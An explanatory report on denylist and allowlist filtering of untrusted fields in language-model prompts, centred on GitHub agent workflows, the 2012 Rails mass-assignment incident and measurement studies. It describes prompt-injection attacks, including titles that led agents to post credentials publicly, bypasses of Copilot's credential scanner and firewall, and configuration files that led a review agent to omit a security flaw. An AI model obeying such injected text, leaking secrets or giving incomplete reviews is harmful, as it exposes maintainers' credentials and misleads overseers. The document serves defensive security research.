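# Default-deny and denylist filtering of untrusted fields in language model input

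## How outside text reaches a language model

Denylist filtering and default-deny filtering are two ways for a program to decide which text it sends to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such programs usually add pieces of emails, web forms, search results and bug reports to their developer's own words, and strangers can write many of those pieces. A stranger's text can change what the model does or expose information that the stranger has no right to see. A denylist filter removes only what someone has listed as bad, while a default-deny filter removes everything except what someone has listed as needed. Network administrators and email providers have long used both, but applying them to language models is harder because of how a model takes in text.

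### From record to prompt

A record is a set of named fields, each with a value. When someone opens an issue (a bug report or a request) in a project on the code-hosting platform GitHub, GitHub can send a record of the event to any program that has subscribed to such events. The sample delivery in GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* contains the action "opened", issue number 1347, the repository (the project's store of code) and the "sender" (the account that triggered the event). GitHub can also sign the delivery, which lets the receiving program verify that it came from GitHub, but not that the person who wrote the issue's title meant well.

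The program then builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. In a worked example from GitHub, a workflow, which is a script that the platform runs when something happens in a repository, checks whether new bug reports contain enough detail. The workflow fetches the issue and inserts its title and body into a template after the words "Title:" and "Body:". The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are to return the word "pass" if the report is complete and otherwise a friendly note on what is missing. The workflow posts any response other than "pass" as a comment under the issue. A simpler template in the same guide uses a single message containing the request for a summary, the words "Issues begin here" and a placeholder for a week's worth of issues.

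Once the program has filled the placeholder, nothing in the text marks where it was. If a reporter pastes an older bug report into the body, including its "Title:" line, the prompt contains two titles, and the model has to infer which one belongs to the new report.

Developers usually write a prompt as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for requests, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such models, explains that software then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model handles text. The software usually puts control tokens between the messages. These tokens are reserved for marking the structure of the input, such as the start of a user's message. Models learn these markers in training, and the documentation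 compares two chat models that share a base model but use different markers because their makers trained them on different formats. If the software leaves out the last marker, which opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

### The missing boundary

In SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, the database language, into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people because a language model has no separate channel for values. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".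 He thinks it very possible that no one will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Developers do train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page, so how well a given model keeps instructions and data apart is an empirical matter. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. They treat a model *g* as a function of two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, which they call the probe, they compare what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits among the instructions:

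sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures the difference between two output distributions, and E is the average over many such triples. A model that simply concatenated its two arguments would score zero, because it would receive the same string in both arrangements. A model that never acted on its data should score high. Nobody can compute this score exactly for a real model, so the researchers check the output for a word that shows the model acted on its data. One of their tests asks for the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has carried out a request it was only supposed to classify. None of the models they tested achieved high separation.

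Those models are old, but more recent work points the same way and suggests a mechanism. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model represents each token as having. They used the same training text under every role, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the role markers. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. The style of a passage, which its writer controls, can therefore outweigh its role markers. This was one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report similar results for others.

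An ordinary model represents a word identically whether it came from the developer or from a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model) of data, so that every token is marked as instruction or data from the first layer on. This makes it easier for a model to ignore commands embedded in the data. It still falls short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and a program that calls an ordinary model lacks even this partial protection.

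### Prompt injection and data leaks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the program's operator or user. In the direct form, the author types the text to the model. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside data the model is given to process. The term "indirect prompt injection" appears in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

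He himself defines prompt injection as something developers do when they join their instructions to untrusted content and then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. This definition has considerable merit, since the weakness exists before any attacker appears. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email assistant instructed to summarise messages and ignore any requests inside them. When a colleague's friendly note about a team event asks the reader to send back a confirmation, the assistant sends one. Although nobody attacked the system, the model treated a sentence meant for the human reader as a command to itself.

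A data leak occurs when private information reaches someone not entitled to it. This can happen through the prompt, as when a program sends a customer's details to an outside company's model, through the model's answer, or through an action such as posting a comment or fetching a web address. An injection can cause a leak, so a filter built to stop injections often has to stop leaks too. But leaks also happen without injections, and some injections, like the candidate's attempt to get an interview, leak nothing.

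### An example: the issue sorter

This report uses one invented example from here on. A small open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, where anyone with an account can open an issue. The people who run the project, called maintainers, have set up an agent, which is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions. The agent labels each new issue "bug", "feature", "question" or "spam" and, if details are missing, posts a public comment asking for them. It can also search for duplicates in a private tracker, where the maintainers keep reports of unfixed security holes.

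Real products come close to this. In a GitHub survey of over 500 maintainers, 60 per cent wanted help sorting issues. GitHub's *Triaging an issue with AI* documents an intake tool of this sort, and GitHub (2025) announced ready-made components that label new issues and scan them for spam.

The event record that reaches the invented agent has eight fields. In this example, a person reporting an issue may attach a branch (a line of changes to the code) with a suggested fix, and the record then includes the branch's name. On GitHub, a branch name belongs to a proposed change, not to an issue. A program can fully check whether a value is allowed in a closed-type field, whereas a free-text field accepts arbitrary text.

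| Field | Who can write it | Kind | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The platform | Closed-type | Positive integer |
| State | The platform at first, later the reporter or a maintainer | Closed-type | "Open" or "closed" |
| Creation time | The platform | Closed-type | Valid date and time |
| Author's relation to the repository | The platform, from the author's history | Closed-type | One of eight fixed words |
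| Labels | Maintainers and the agent | Closed-type, while the maintainers keep a fixed set | Membership of that set |
| Title | Anyone with an account | Free-text | Length and characters, never intent |
| Body | Anyone with an account | Free-text | Length and characters, never intent |
| Branch name | Anyone who suggests a fix | Free-text in effect | Syntax, never intent |

An untrusted field is one that someone outside the operator's control can write. The last three rows are the obvious examples. Branch names look technical and are easy to overlook, but they can contain whole sentences with hyphens between the words. GitHub's *Script injections*, a warning about workflows that run outsiders' text as program code, lists branch names among the less obvious sources of untrusted input because the rules for them are so loose. It also lists titles and bodies as suspect fields. The warning isn't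 about language models, but outsiders' text is a risk to any program that might treat it as instructions.

Outsiders also have some influence over the closed-type fields. A reporter determines an issue's creation time by choosing when to open it. GitHub lists eight values for the author's relation to the repository, from "owner" down to "none", and an outsider can move from "none" to "contributor" by getting a change into the code. But an outsider cannot put a sentence in these fields, so at worst the agent receives a misleading value from a short list.

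Maintainers may not see all of the body. A browser shows them the formatted page, while the model receives the source text, including comments that the browser hides. In a 2026 security report, Microsoft described injection attempts it had found in public repositories that relied on this difference. It also described a pattern common to many vendors' tools, in which untrusted text from an event goes into a prompt, the program acts on the model's output, and the agent has access to secrets.

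A stranger's issue body could steer the issue sorter into applying a wrong label, or into posting a public comment that repeats an unfixed security hole from the private tracker. The same filter on the issue body guards against both harms. However, the fields an outsider can write are not always the fields that hold private information. Anyone can write an issue's title, but it is already public, so it contains nothing to leak. A maintainer's entry in the private tracker comes from a trusted person but would do great damage in a public comment. The filter's designer therefore has to know who can write each field and who may read it.

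### Two kinds of list, five levels

A denylist names what a program refuses and lets everything else through, while an allowlist names what it accepts and keeps everything else out. An allowlist therefore implements default-deny, the rule that a program refuses anything not expressly permitted. With a denylist, the issue sorter might copy the whole record into the prompt except for the branch name. With an allowlist, it might copy only the number, labels and title. Even if the two lists admitted the same fields today, a field the platform added later would pass the denylist but not the allowlist, which is the main reason for preferring one to the other.

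An allowlist can still be unsafe. GitHub's bug-report workflow in effect allowlists fields, since it uses only the record's title and body, but any stranger can write prose in both fields.

A list can filter by author as well as by field. GitHub's sample workflows include a duplicate finder that runs unless a bot opened the issue, which is a one-entry denylist, and a welcome message that is sent only if the author is a first-time contributor, which is a one-entry allowlist. Neither rule is there for security, but the same line of code could keep strangers' issues away from an agent. Such a rule must also handle unidentified authors, because GitHub fills the sender field with a placeholder account named "ghost" when it cannot tell who caused an event.

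Once the program has let a field in, a list can filter the field's text by character or by meaning. A character filter might refuse invisible characters or anything that spells out a control token. A denylist of meanings might hold phrases typical of injections, or a detector (a model trained to label a text as containing an injection or not) might replace the phrases. An allowlist of meanings is harder to picture, but one example is "accept only text that describes a fault in this program". The two kinds of filter behave very differently in practice because only characters can be listed in full.

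The last level, the destination, covers where the model's answer may go and which actions it may trigger. Red Hat, a software company, sorts protective controls by when they act: on the input, on the output, or when the model calls a tool. A list of destinations belongs to the last two groups, while the other four levels act before the model reads anything. GitHub's spam workflow has no such list. It asks the model for one of four words and adds any answer other than "ok" to the issue as a label, which the platform creates if the repository doesn't already have it. Text from a stranger's issue could therefore end up in the labels field, which the table above assigns to the maintainers and the agent. The program could prevent this by checking the answer against the four permitted words before using it.

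## What each kind of list does with a case nobody foresaw

The choice between a denylist and an allowlist matters most when something arrives that is on neither list. Let *U* be everything that could reach the filter, such as every field a platform might ever put in an issue record. Let *D* be the dangerous part of *U*, and *N* the part the task needs. *D* and *N* can overlap, as they do in an issue's title. A denylist *B* admits everything in *U* that is not in *B* (*U* − *B*), while an allowlist *A* admits only *A*.

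| | Denylist *B* | Allowlist *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Admits | *U* − *B* | *A* |
| Dangerous items that get in | *D* − *B* | *D* ∩ *A* (in both *D* and *A*) |
| Needed items that get lost | *N* ∩ *B* | *N* − *A* |

A field that nobody foresaw is on neither list, so a denylist admits it and an allowlist drops it. Nobody notices when the denylist admits a dangerous field, but someone usually complains when the allowlist drops a field the task needs.

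The other two cells contain items that somebody considered and listed anyway, so a different default would not help with them. Even a perfect allowlist, one containing exactly *N*, admits every field that is both needed and dangerous.

### The argument for default-deny

The case for refusing whatever nobody has permitted rests on five premises:

1. Sooner or later, something will reach the filter that its designer never considered.
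2. Some of those things will be dangerous.
3. A designer can list what a task needs more reliably than what might do harm.
4. Losing something useful does less damage than admitting something dangerous, partly because people notice the loss sooner.
5. Everything that reaches the model passes through the filter, and each entry on the allowlist is narrow.

That dangerous novelties will turn up shows only that a denylist will eventually fail. An allowlist will eventually fail too, by losing something useful, so the argument depends on how the two failures compare. Suppose a new field has probability *p* of being dangerous and probability *q* of being needed. Admitting a dangerous field does harm *h* per day for the *t* days until someone notices. Refusing a needed field costs *c* per day for *s* days. Refusal is then the better default when

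*p* × *h* × *t* > *q* × *c* × *s*

Hardly anyone knows these numbers, but the inequality shows that the better default depends heavily on how long each mistake goes unnoticed. If new fields are ten times as likely to be useful as dangerous, and both mistakes do equal harm per day, refusing them by default is still better when a dangerous field goes unnoticed more than ten times as long as a missing useful one.

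### A record with 40 fields

In a hypothetical example, a supplier's records have 40 fields, and outsiders can write free text in 12 of them. The task needs 6 fields, including 2 of those 12. One developer writes a denylist of the other 10 free-text fields, and another writes an allowlist of the 6 needed fields. The supplier later adds 5 fields, and outsiders can write free text in 2 of them.

| | Fields in the record | Fields the denylist admits | Of these, attacker-writable text | Fields the allowlist admits | Of these, attacker-writable text |
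|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| After | 45 | 35 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Before the change, a test for injections might not have distinguished the two programs, since strangers could write to the model through the same two fields in both. After the change, the program with the denylist lets strangers write through four fields, although its code is the same. The developer can fix this by adding two entries to the denylist, if someone tells her about the new fields.

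The denylist also let through 24 fields that the task did not need, and now lets through 29. Outsiders cannot write free text in most of these, but some may contain private information, such as an email address. A denylist written to block injections does not protect against leaks, so the developer would need a second one. The allowlist reduces both risks because its author could leave fields out without identifying what was wrong with them.

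Suppliers do add fields. GitHub classes a new response field in its REST API, the interface through which programs request records, as an "additive" change. It makes additive changes available in all supported versions, so a program that asks for an older version can still receive the new field. GitHub promises advance notice of breaking changes, which include removing or renaming a response field. These changes would make an allowlist lose a field it admits, so its author can expect a warning. The promise does not cover additions, which a denylist's author most needs to know about.

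### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

The default-deny rule is one of eight design principles in the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They call it "fail-safe defaults", which means basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so denying access by default is safer. If a mechanism that grants permission is badly built, it tends to fail by refusing access, which people detect quickly. A badly built mechanism that excludes access tends to fail by allowing it, which "may go unnoticed in normal use" because ordinary users don't usually attempt things they shouldn't.

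Saltzer and Schroeder also observe that preventing all unauthorised use is a "negative" requirement, and that proving a system meets it requires showing that the designers anticipated every threat. The developer with the 10-entry denylist has to show this for every field the supplier has now or adds later. The developer with the allowlist has to defend only six decisions, although the two that concern free text are no easier to defend than before.

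Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. The issue sorter could easily violate it, because its filter examines the event record but the agent also searches the private tracker for duplicates. If a maintainer has pasted a stranger's email into the tracker, the search can bring that text to the model unfiltered. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A reporter can edit a title after the filter has examined it, so a program that fetches the issue again has to check it again.

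Least privilege means that every program has only the privileges it needs to do its job. This is a reason to leave out the 24 superfluous fields even if nobody can name a danger in them. It is also a reason to ask whether the agent should have the duplicate search, since an agent that can't read about unfixed security holes can't publish them, whatever a stranger writes in an issue.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as lessons from experience, because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. Their main concern was who may read or change a stored object, so their reasoning strongly supports admitting only permitted fields but does not cover the text inside those fields.

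### The mass-assignment incident at GitHub

The best-known precedent for filtering by named field comes from web forms. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, lets a developer copy all the fields of a submitted form into a database record with a single instruction, which is called mass assignment. The form may show only two fields, but a visitor can submit a third named after another attribute of the record. Willis (2012) explained in *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* that Rails accepted any such field by default. It offered both an allowlist and a denylist, but neither was active until a developer switched it on.

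On 1 March 2012 Egor Homakov, a GitHub user, asked the Rails developers whether they should make the allowlist compulsory. The next day he used the weakness on GitHub, a Rails application, to date a bug report to the year 3012. A Rails developer replied that the existing default had more advantages than the alternative, and that whoever wrote an application was responsible for securing it.

At 8:49 on the morning of 4 March, according to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), Homakov exploited the form for updating public keys, which GitHub uses to recognise a user's computer. He added his own key to the Rails organisation's account and then put a new file into the project. GitHub released a fix 64 minutes later and found that he had compromised three accounts. It said the root cause was a failure to check incoming form fields properly. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE 2012 2055*,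 the vulnerability's catalogue entry, identifies the field as the key's user ID, which determines whose key it is. GitHub suspended Homakov, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) announced that it had found no malicious intent.

Outsiders could change a public key's owner on GitHub simply because no one had forbidden it. Homakov had suggested that Rails at least put some obvious fields, such as the creation date, on a denylist. That would have stopped the bug report dated in the future, but it is much less clear that anyone would have thought to list a public key's owner.

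The incident is better evidence about defaults than about lists, since GitHub's developers already had both kinds of list available. Willis mentions a 2008 article reporting that four of the five most popular Rails applications had the same weakness. He also recalls that PHP, another language for building websites, once let form fields set a program's internal variables by default. Defenders of this behavior pointed out that existing applications relied on it and that anyone worried about security could switch it off, but PHP eventually dropped it.

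Rails changed its default soon after the attack. Later that month its creator, dhh (2012), announced a different form of the check in *Strong parameters*, which would become standard in version 4.0. The new form moved the decision from the code that represents the database record to the controller, the code that handles a visitor's request. The program may not copy fields into a record until the developer has "explicitly enumerated" them (Ruby on Rails, *Strong Parameters*). In an example in Ruby on Rails' *Action Controller Parameters*, a visitor submits a name, an age and the role "admin". The program permits only the name and age, so the record keeps the ordinary role "user".

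An allowlist of fields solves the problem completely in Rails because the danger lay in which fields got in, and the allowlist controls that. A visitor can type anything as a name, and the database will just store it. A language model may treat the name as an instruction, so the same allowlist does less for a prompt than it did for Rails.

### When a denylist is good enough

A denylist blocks every dangerous value if it contains all of *D*. This can happen when someone other than the attacker determines what is dangerous and publishes a full list, as with the control tokens of a particular model. It can also happen when *U* is small and fully known. If a field can only be "open" or "closed", refusing "closed" has the same effect as permitting only "open", because no unforeseen value can occur.

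But new values can be added to a closed set. GitHub counts new enum values (new words in a field with a fixed vocabulary) as additive changes. Suppose the issue sorter ignores anyone whose relation to the repository is "none". If GitHub added a ninth word for a new category of outsider, that rule would let those people in, whereas a rule that admitted only "owner" and "member" would not.

There are also tasks for which nobody can write the allowlist in advance. A maintainer who asks an agent to find out why the project's tests keep failing does not know which fields, files or web pages will matter. An allowlist broad enough for this task admits most of *U*, and a narrow one leaves the agent with nothing to investigate. Default-deny for fields suits repetitive work such as labelling issues, where the designer knows beforehand what the answer depends on. For open-ended work, she has to restrict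 something else, most obviously what the agent may do.

### How an allowlist loses its meaning

An allowlist filters nothing if its entries match everything. In Rails, a developer can write `permit!` to admit every field at once. According to the instructions for the original plug-in, as reproduced by Human Coders, developers should use it with extreme care because it admits "all current and future model attributes". With that entry, *A* equals *U*, and the program admits any field added later, just as it would with an empty denylist.

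Such an exception can spread beyond the code that needed it. makandra's *Do not use "permit!" for params* points out that the method also changes the original object, so all the code that uses the object afterwards receives it with every field permitted. Developers working on that code may never see the line that removed the check. Brakeman's *Mass Assignment*, the documentation for a program that scans Rails code for security flaws, includes a warning about `permit!`. The scanner also looks for fields that are dangerous to permit even by name, such as an account number, because an attacker who can set it may be able to alter other people's records.

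Partial wildcards are harder to spot. If a permitted field is itself a group of fields, the developer must decide whether to permit the whole group. Ruby on Rails allows this, but its documentation warns that it "opens the door to arbitrary input". If the developer names the group without listing its members, Rails returns an empty group, which is the safer way to interpret a vague instruction. In the 40-field example, suppose one of the 6 permitted fields is a group called "reporter" and the supplier puts its two new free-text fields inside it. A developer who permitted the whole group now admits four attacker-writable texts, as many as the denylist does, although her code still lists six names.

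Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a mechanism to be based on permission in its inner workings as well as its outward appearance. At first, the new Rails check met only half of that standard. Schlumberger (2014), in *strong parameters safety issue enables accidental mass assignment*, objected that the check relied on a marker attached to the submitted fields. If a developer's code converted the fields into an ordinary object, the marker disappeared, and Rails treated its absence as permission. The default-deny filter therefore contained a default-allow rule. According to the documentation for later versions, Ruby on Rails closed this gap by producing an error when code tries to convert unfiltered fields.

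An allowlist entry can also become unsafe over time, as when a web domain expires and a stranger registers it. Allowlists therefore need review, but less urgently than denylists do, because the reviewer can check the existing entries instead of searching for every new threat since the last review.

### When refusal does the harm

A "fail-safe" default refuses access, but Saltzer and Schroeder did not think refusal was always safe. They counted unauthorised denial of use, in which an intruder stops legitimate users from working, as a security violation alongside theft and tampering. A strict filter can let an outsider do this. If the issue sorter processes a week's issues together and rejects the whole batch when one contains an unexpected value, any reporter who can produce such a value can stop the sorter.

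Some fields restrict what a reader may do with the rest of the record, and dropping one of them in effect lifts the restriction. Suppose that one of the supplier's 5 new fields marks an issue as concerning an unfixed security hole, which nobody should discuss in public. The denylist admits the mark, but the allowlist drops it, and the issue sorter then posts a public comment asking for more details. In this case default-deny has contributed to the leak it was meant to prevent.

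*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter but insiders can use to leave in an emergency. A door locked in both directions would apply "deny" more thoroughly, but it would be much worse because it would trap people inside during an emergency.

A designer who knows that a field matters can require it as well as permit it. According to Ruby on Rails, a Rails request that lacks a required field fails with an error. The issue sorter could similarly refuse to post a comment unless the record includes a field showing whether the issue is sensitive. But a designer cannot require a field she did not foresee. In that case, the protection has to come from a default on the action, under which the agent posts nothing in public unless a maintainer has approved the comment.

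### Losses that nobody notices

People also don't always detect a wrongful refusal quickly. By default, Ruby on Rails logs unpermitted fields during development and testing, but in live use it drops them without logging them. In *Strong params should default to raising in test env*, a discussion among Rails users, one developer says his team forgot to permit a field that the program needed. Their tests sent the field but still passed because other code supplied a substitute value, and no one noticed the line in the log, so the mistake reached the live system. In a separate discussion, *Unpermitted strong parameter lost in logs*, another developer reports making Rails raise an error instead during development, though he does not recommend this for live systems.

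Language models probably make such losses harder to see. A conventional program will often stop with an error when an expected value is missing. A model that receives an issue without its body can still choose one of the four labels, and the label will look like any other. Similarly, if the supplier moves the "steps to reproduce" out of the body and into a new field, which the allowlist drops, the issue sorter will ask reporters for information they have already given. The reporters may be annoyed, but the agent will appear to the maintainers to be working normally.

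In the earlier inequality, *s* is larger than Saltzer and Schroeder assumed, so the advantage of default-deny is smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, because wrong labels and foolish questions accumulate in public, where someone can eventually see a pattern, while an exploitable field that the filter admits may show no symptoms until an attacker uses it.

Developers can also reduce *s* with little work. *attr_accessible to Strong Parameters*, a guide to adopting the new Rails check, has developers first log what the check would have refused in live use, and enforce it only later. This reveals much of *N* − *A* before any of it is refused, although a program with no older filter remains exposed in the meantime. Once the allowlist is in force, the program can record the names of the fields it drops, but not their values, which may be private, and alert someone when a new name appears. A program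 with a denylist could send the same alert about an unfamiliar field, but the model would already have read the field unless the program held the record back.

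## Choosing which fields, and whose, may enter the prompt

The developers in the 40-field example decided which fields to send, but many projects on GitHub run agents for which nobody made that decision. Their workflows paste the text of every new issue or pull request into the agent's prompt, whoever wrote it. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the project's code. Like an issue, it has a title, a body and comments, and on a public project anyone with an account can usually open one. Since late 2025, researchers have shown what a stranger can do with such an agent, and GitHub has built a system that selects text by field and author.

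### Agents that read whatever arrives

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described the weakness in December 2025 for Aikido Security, a company that sells code scanners. Its main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where a workflow used the agent to sort new issues. The workflow copied each issue's title and body into environment variables (named values that one program passes to another), and the prompt referred to those variables. This protects against script injection, because the shell (the program that runs typed commands) never treats the text as part of a command, but not against prompt injection, because the model still reads the same words.

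The agent had credentials for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub, and one of its few commands could edit an issue. Aikido's researchers tested it on a private copy of the repository with dummy credentials. They opened an issue that began with a complaint about a login button and continued with a passage formatted like an extra section of the project's instructions. The model followed the passage and replaced the issue's text with the credentials. Limiting an agent to a few commands does not protect a secret if the agent can still read it and edit a public page. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

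Daelman also reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this weakness. He does not name the companies, and his employer sells a tool for finding the weakness, so the number warrants some caution.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". The first attack in his post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), targeted Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests. The tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, placed no limit on the model's commands and let those commands read every credential in its environment. Guan wrote a title that made the model look up the credentials and report them as a security "finding" in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity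 9.4 out of 10 and blocked the command he had used. Guan replied that another ordinary command reveals the same information, so this one-entry denylist left the weakness in place. He recommends allowlists for an agent's tools, secrets and network access.

He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then got Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its own key as a public comment. GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected, but all three of its additional controls failed. One control removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but not from the programs running beside it, where the agent could still read them. A scanner looked for the characters that begin GitHub credentials, so a simple change of encoding hid them. The firewall allowed connections only to listed destinations, but GitHub was one of them because the agent delivers its work there.

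Somebody also had to assign the issue to Copilot before it would start, but this did not help because Guan had put his instructions in a hidden comment, and the person assigning the issue saw only a harmless request. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's plans for its workflow system now include more narrowly scoped credentials and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

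All of these were researchers' demonstrations, but attackers do post to public repositories in bulk. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 posts with hidden shell commands in 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands were meant for workflows that paste outsiders' text into shell code, not for language models, and Radware found evidence in only two cases that they ran. But the attacker evidently did not need to know much about each target, and neither would somebody sending prompt injections.

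### How many workflows are open

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured how common the weakness is. They first examined actions, the ready-made components from which developers assemble workflows. Of 1,033 actions that looked AI-related, 453 accepted a prompt from the developer and only 21 had a setting to restrict who could trigger the model. Since 301 of the 1,033 did not use a language model, the fairer share is 21 of 732, or about 3 per cent.

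They then built TaintAWI, a program that analyses a workflow without running it. It marks every value that an outsider can write as tainted, including titles, bodies, comments and branch names, and follows these values through the workflow. If a tainted value enters a prompt, TaintAWI marks the model's answer as tainted too. It reports a weakness when a tainted value reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, or when a tainted answer reaches a script that changes something. It does not report one if the workflow effectively checks who triggered it. Telling the model to ignore injections does not prevent a report, because that instruction is only more text for the same model to process.

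TaintAWI found 881 workflows with such a path among 13,392. A guard blocked the path in 362 of these, leaving 519. The researchers read all 519 and judged that an outsider could exploit 496, or nearly 4 per cent of all the workflows. The path began in an issue's title or body in 429 of the 496. In 419 it ran through the model's answer into a script, as in GitHub's spam workflow, where the answer becomes a label.

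"Exploit" here means that the researchers showed a stranger's words could reach a place where they might do damage. They did not attack the repositories, and some of the models might have refused. Still, in 24 of the 26 replies the researchers had received, maintainers accepted the problem or reported a fix. The researchers also cite a real compromise, Clinejection, in which an injection through an issue was one step towards the unauthorised publication of a software package.

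One of the affected workflows belongs to OpenAI's own Codex repository and closely resembles the issue sorter. It inserted a new issue's title and body into a prompt, asked the agent for labels, and passed the answer to a script that applied them. The Codex action has an allowlist of people who may trigger it, but the workflow set this to an asterisk, which disabled the filter by allowing everyone, much as `permit!` does in Rails. The maintainers' choice was understandable, because a program that labels issues from the public has to run when anyone opens one.

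The default setting seems to matter a great deal. Daelman reports that the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for people with write permission unless the developer changes this. The next table gives the share of workflows using each of four popular actions that Wang and colleagues found to be exploitable.

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share | Check on who triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
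| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | On by default |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | On by default |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | None when studied |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | None |

Part of the difference may come from what people use each action for, and some from copying, since seven of the repaired or accepted AI Inference workflows have the same file name, `summary.yml`. But the pattern agrees with another of the study's results. Of the 881 workflows with a path, the action supplied an effective guard in 335, and the workflow's own developer had written one in only 56. Most developers evidently keep whatever protection they receive, as Rails developers did in 2012.

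Wang and colleagues advise developers of public workflows to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the rest with a restricted command. The number is a closed-type field, so this keeps strangers' text out of the template. However, the agent still reads that text when it fetches the issue, so the advice helps only if something filters what the agent fetches. Daelman found that he could almost always extract a privileged credential from a Claude Code workflow open to everyone, even when Claude fetched the text itself.

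### Text that no template mentions

An agent may also read text that its prompt template never refers to. Coding agents look in the repository for configuration files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, where maintainers explain the project's conventions. When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow typically copies the proposed code onto the machine where the agent runs. If a stranger's pull request adds or changes a configuration file, the agent can load that version as instructions from the project.

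In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. Every company's agent failed against at least one serious attack.

Six of the nine models refused every instruction that arrived in an issue or pull request body, apart from a separate attack that only made the agent do expensive extra work. But seven followed both attacks that arrived in a configuration file. In one of these, a pull request contained a deliberate security flaw and a configuration file instructing the reviewer to leave that kind of flaw to another team. Claude's review did not mention the flaw, although Claude had reported it when the file was absent.

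The researchers calculate that an attack that fails in all five runs could still succeed up to 43 per cent of the time, and the companies may have changed their products since then. Newer models are not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both.

The researchers also tested several defences against nine attacks delivered by pull request, and counted how many of five legitimate reviews the agent could still complete.

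| Defence | Reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Leave no GitHub credential on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the proposed code | 4 | 3 |
| Those three together | 4 | 2 |
| Refuse authors who are not on a trusted list | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0 |

Removing Markdown files (text files with simple formatting, like the two named above) is a denylist, so it blocks only the file type it names. The makers of the agents decide which files count as configuration, and they keep adding more. Gemini CLI already reads custom commands from a different type of file, which this defence would let through. A default-deny version would load configuration only from code that the maintainers have already merged.

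Filtering by author stopped all nine attacks, but mainly because all nine came from accounts outside the trusted list. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the choice of attacks and would not extend to a malicious file that somebody had merged earlier. The defence works by refusing to review outsiders' pull requests, which is a drawback for a project that depends on them.

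Their attack on the project's budget illustrates an advantage of filtering before the model reads anything. A pull request with a maximum-length body that asked for a very long answer cost the project about $1.11 when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused. Only filtering the text out before it reached the model would have avoided the charge entirely.

### The expression list in GitHub Agentic Workflows

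GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's system for building such agents. A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in a file, in ordinary language, and uses an expression to mark each place where the program should insert a value. For example, `github.event.issue.number` stands for the number of the issue that triggered the run. A compiler turns the file into a workflow, so the system can reject an expression before any agent runs.

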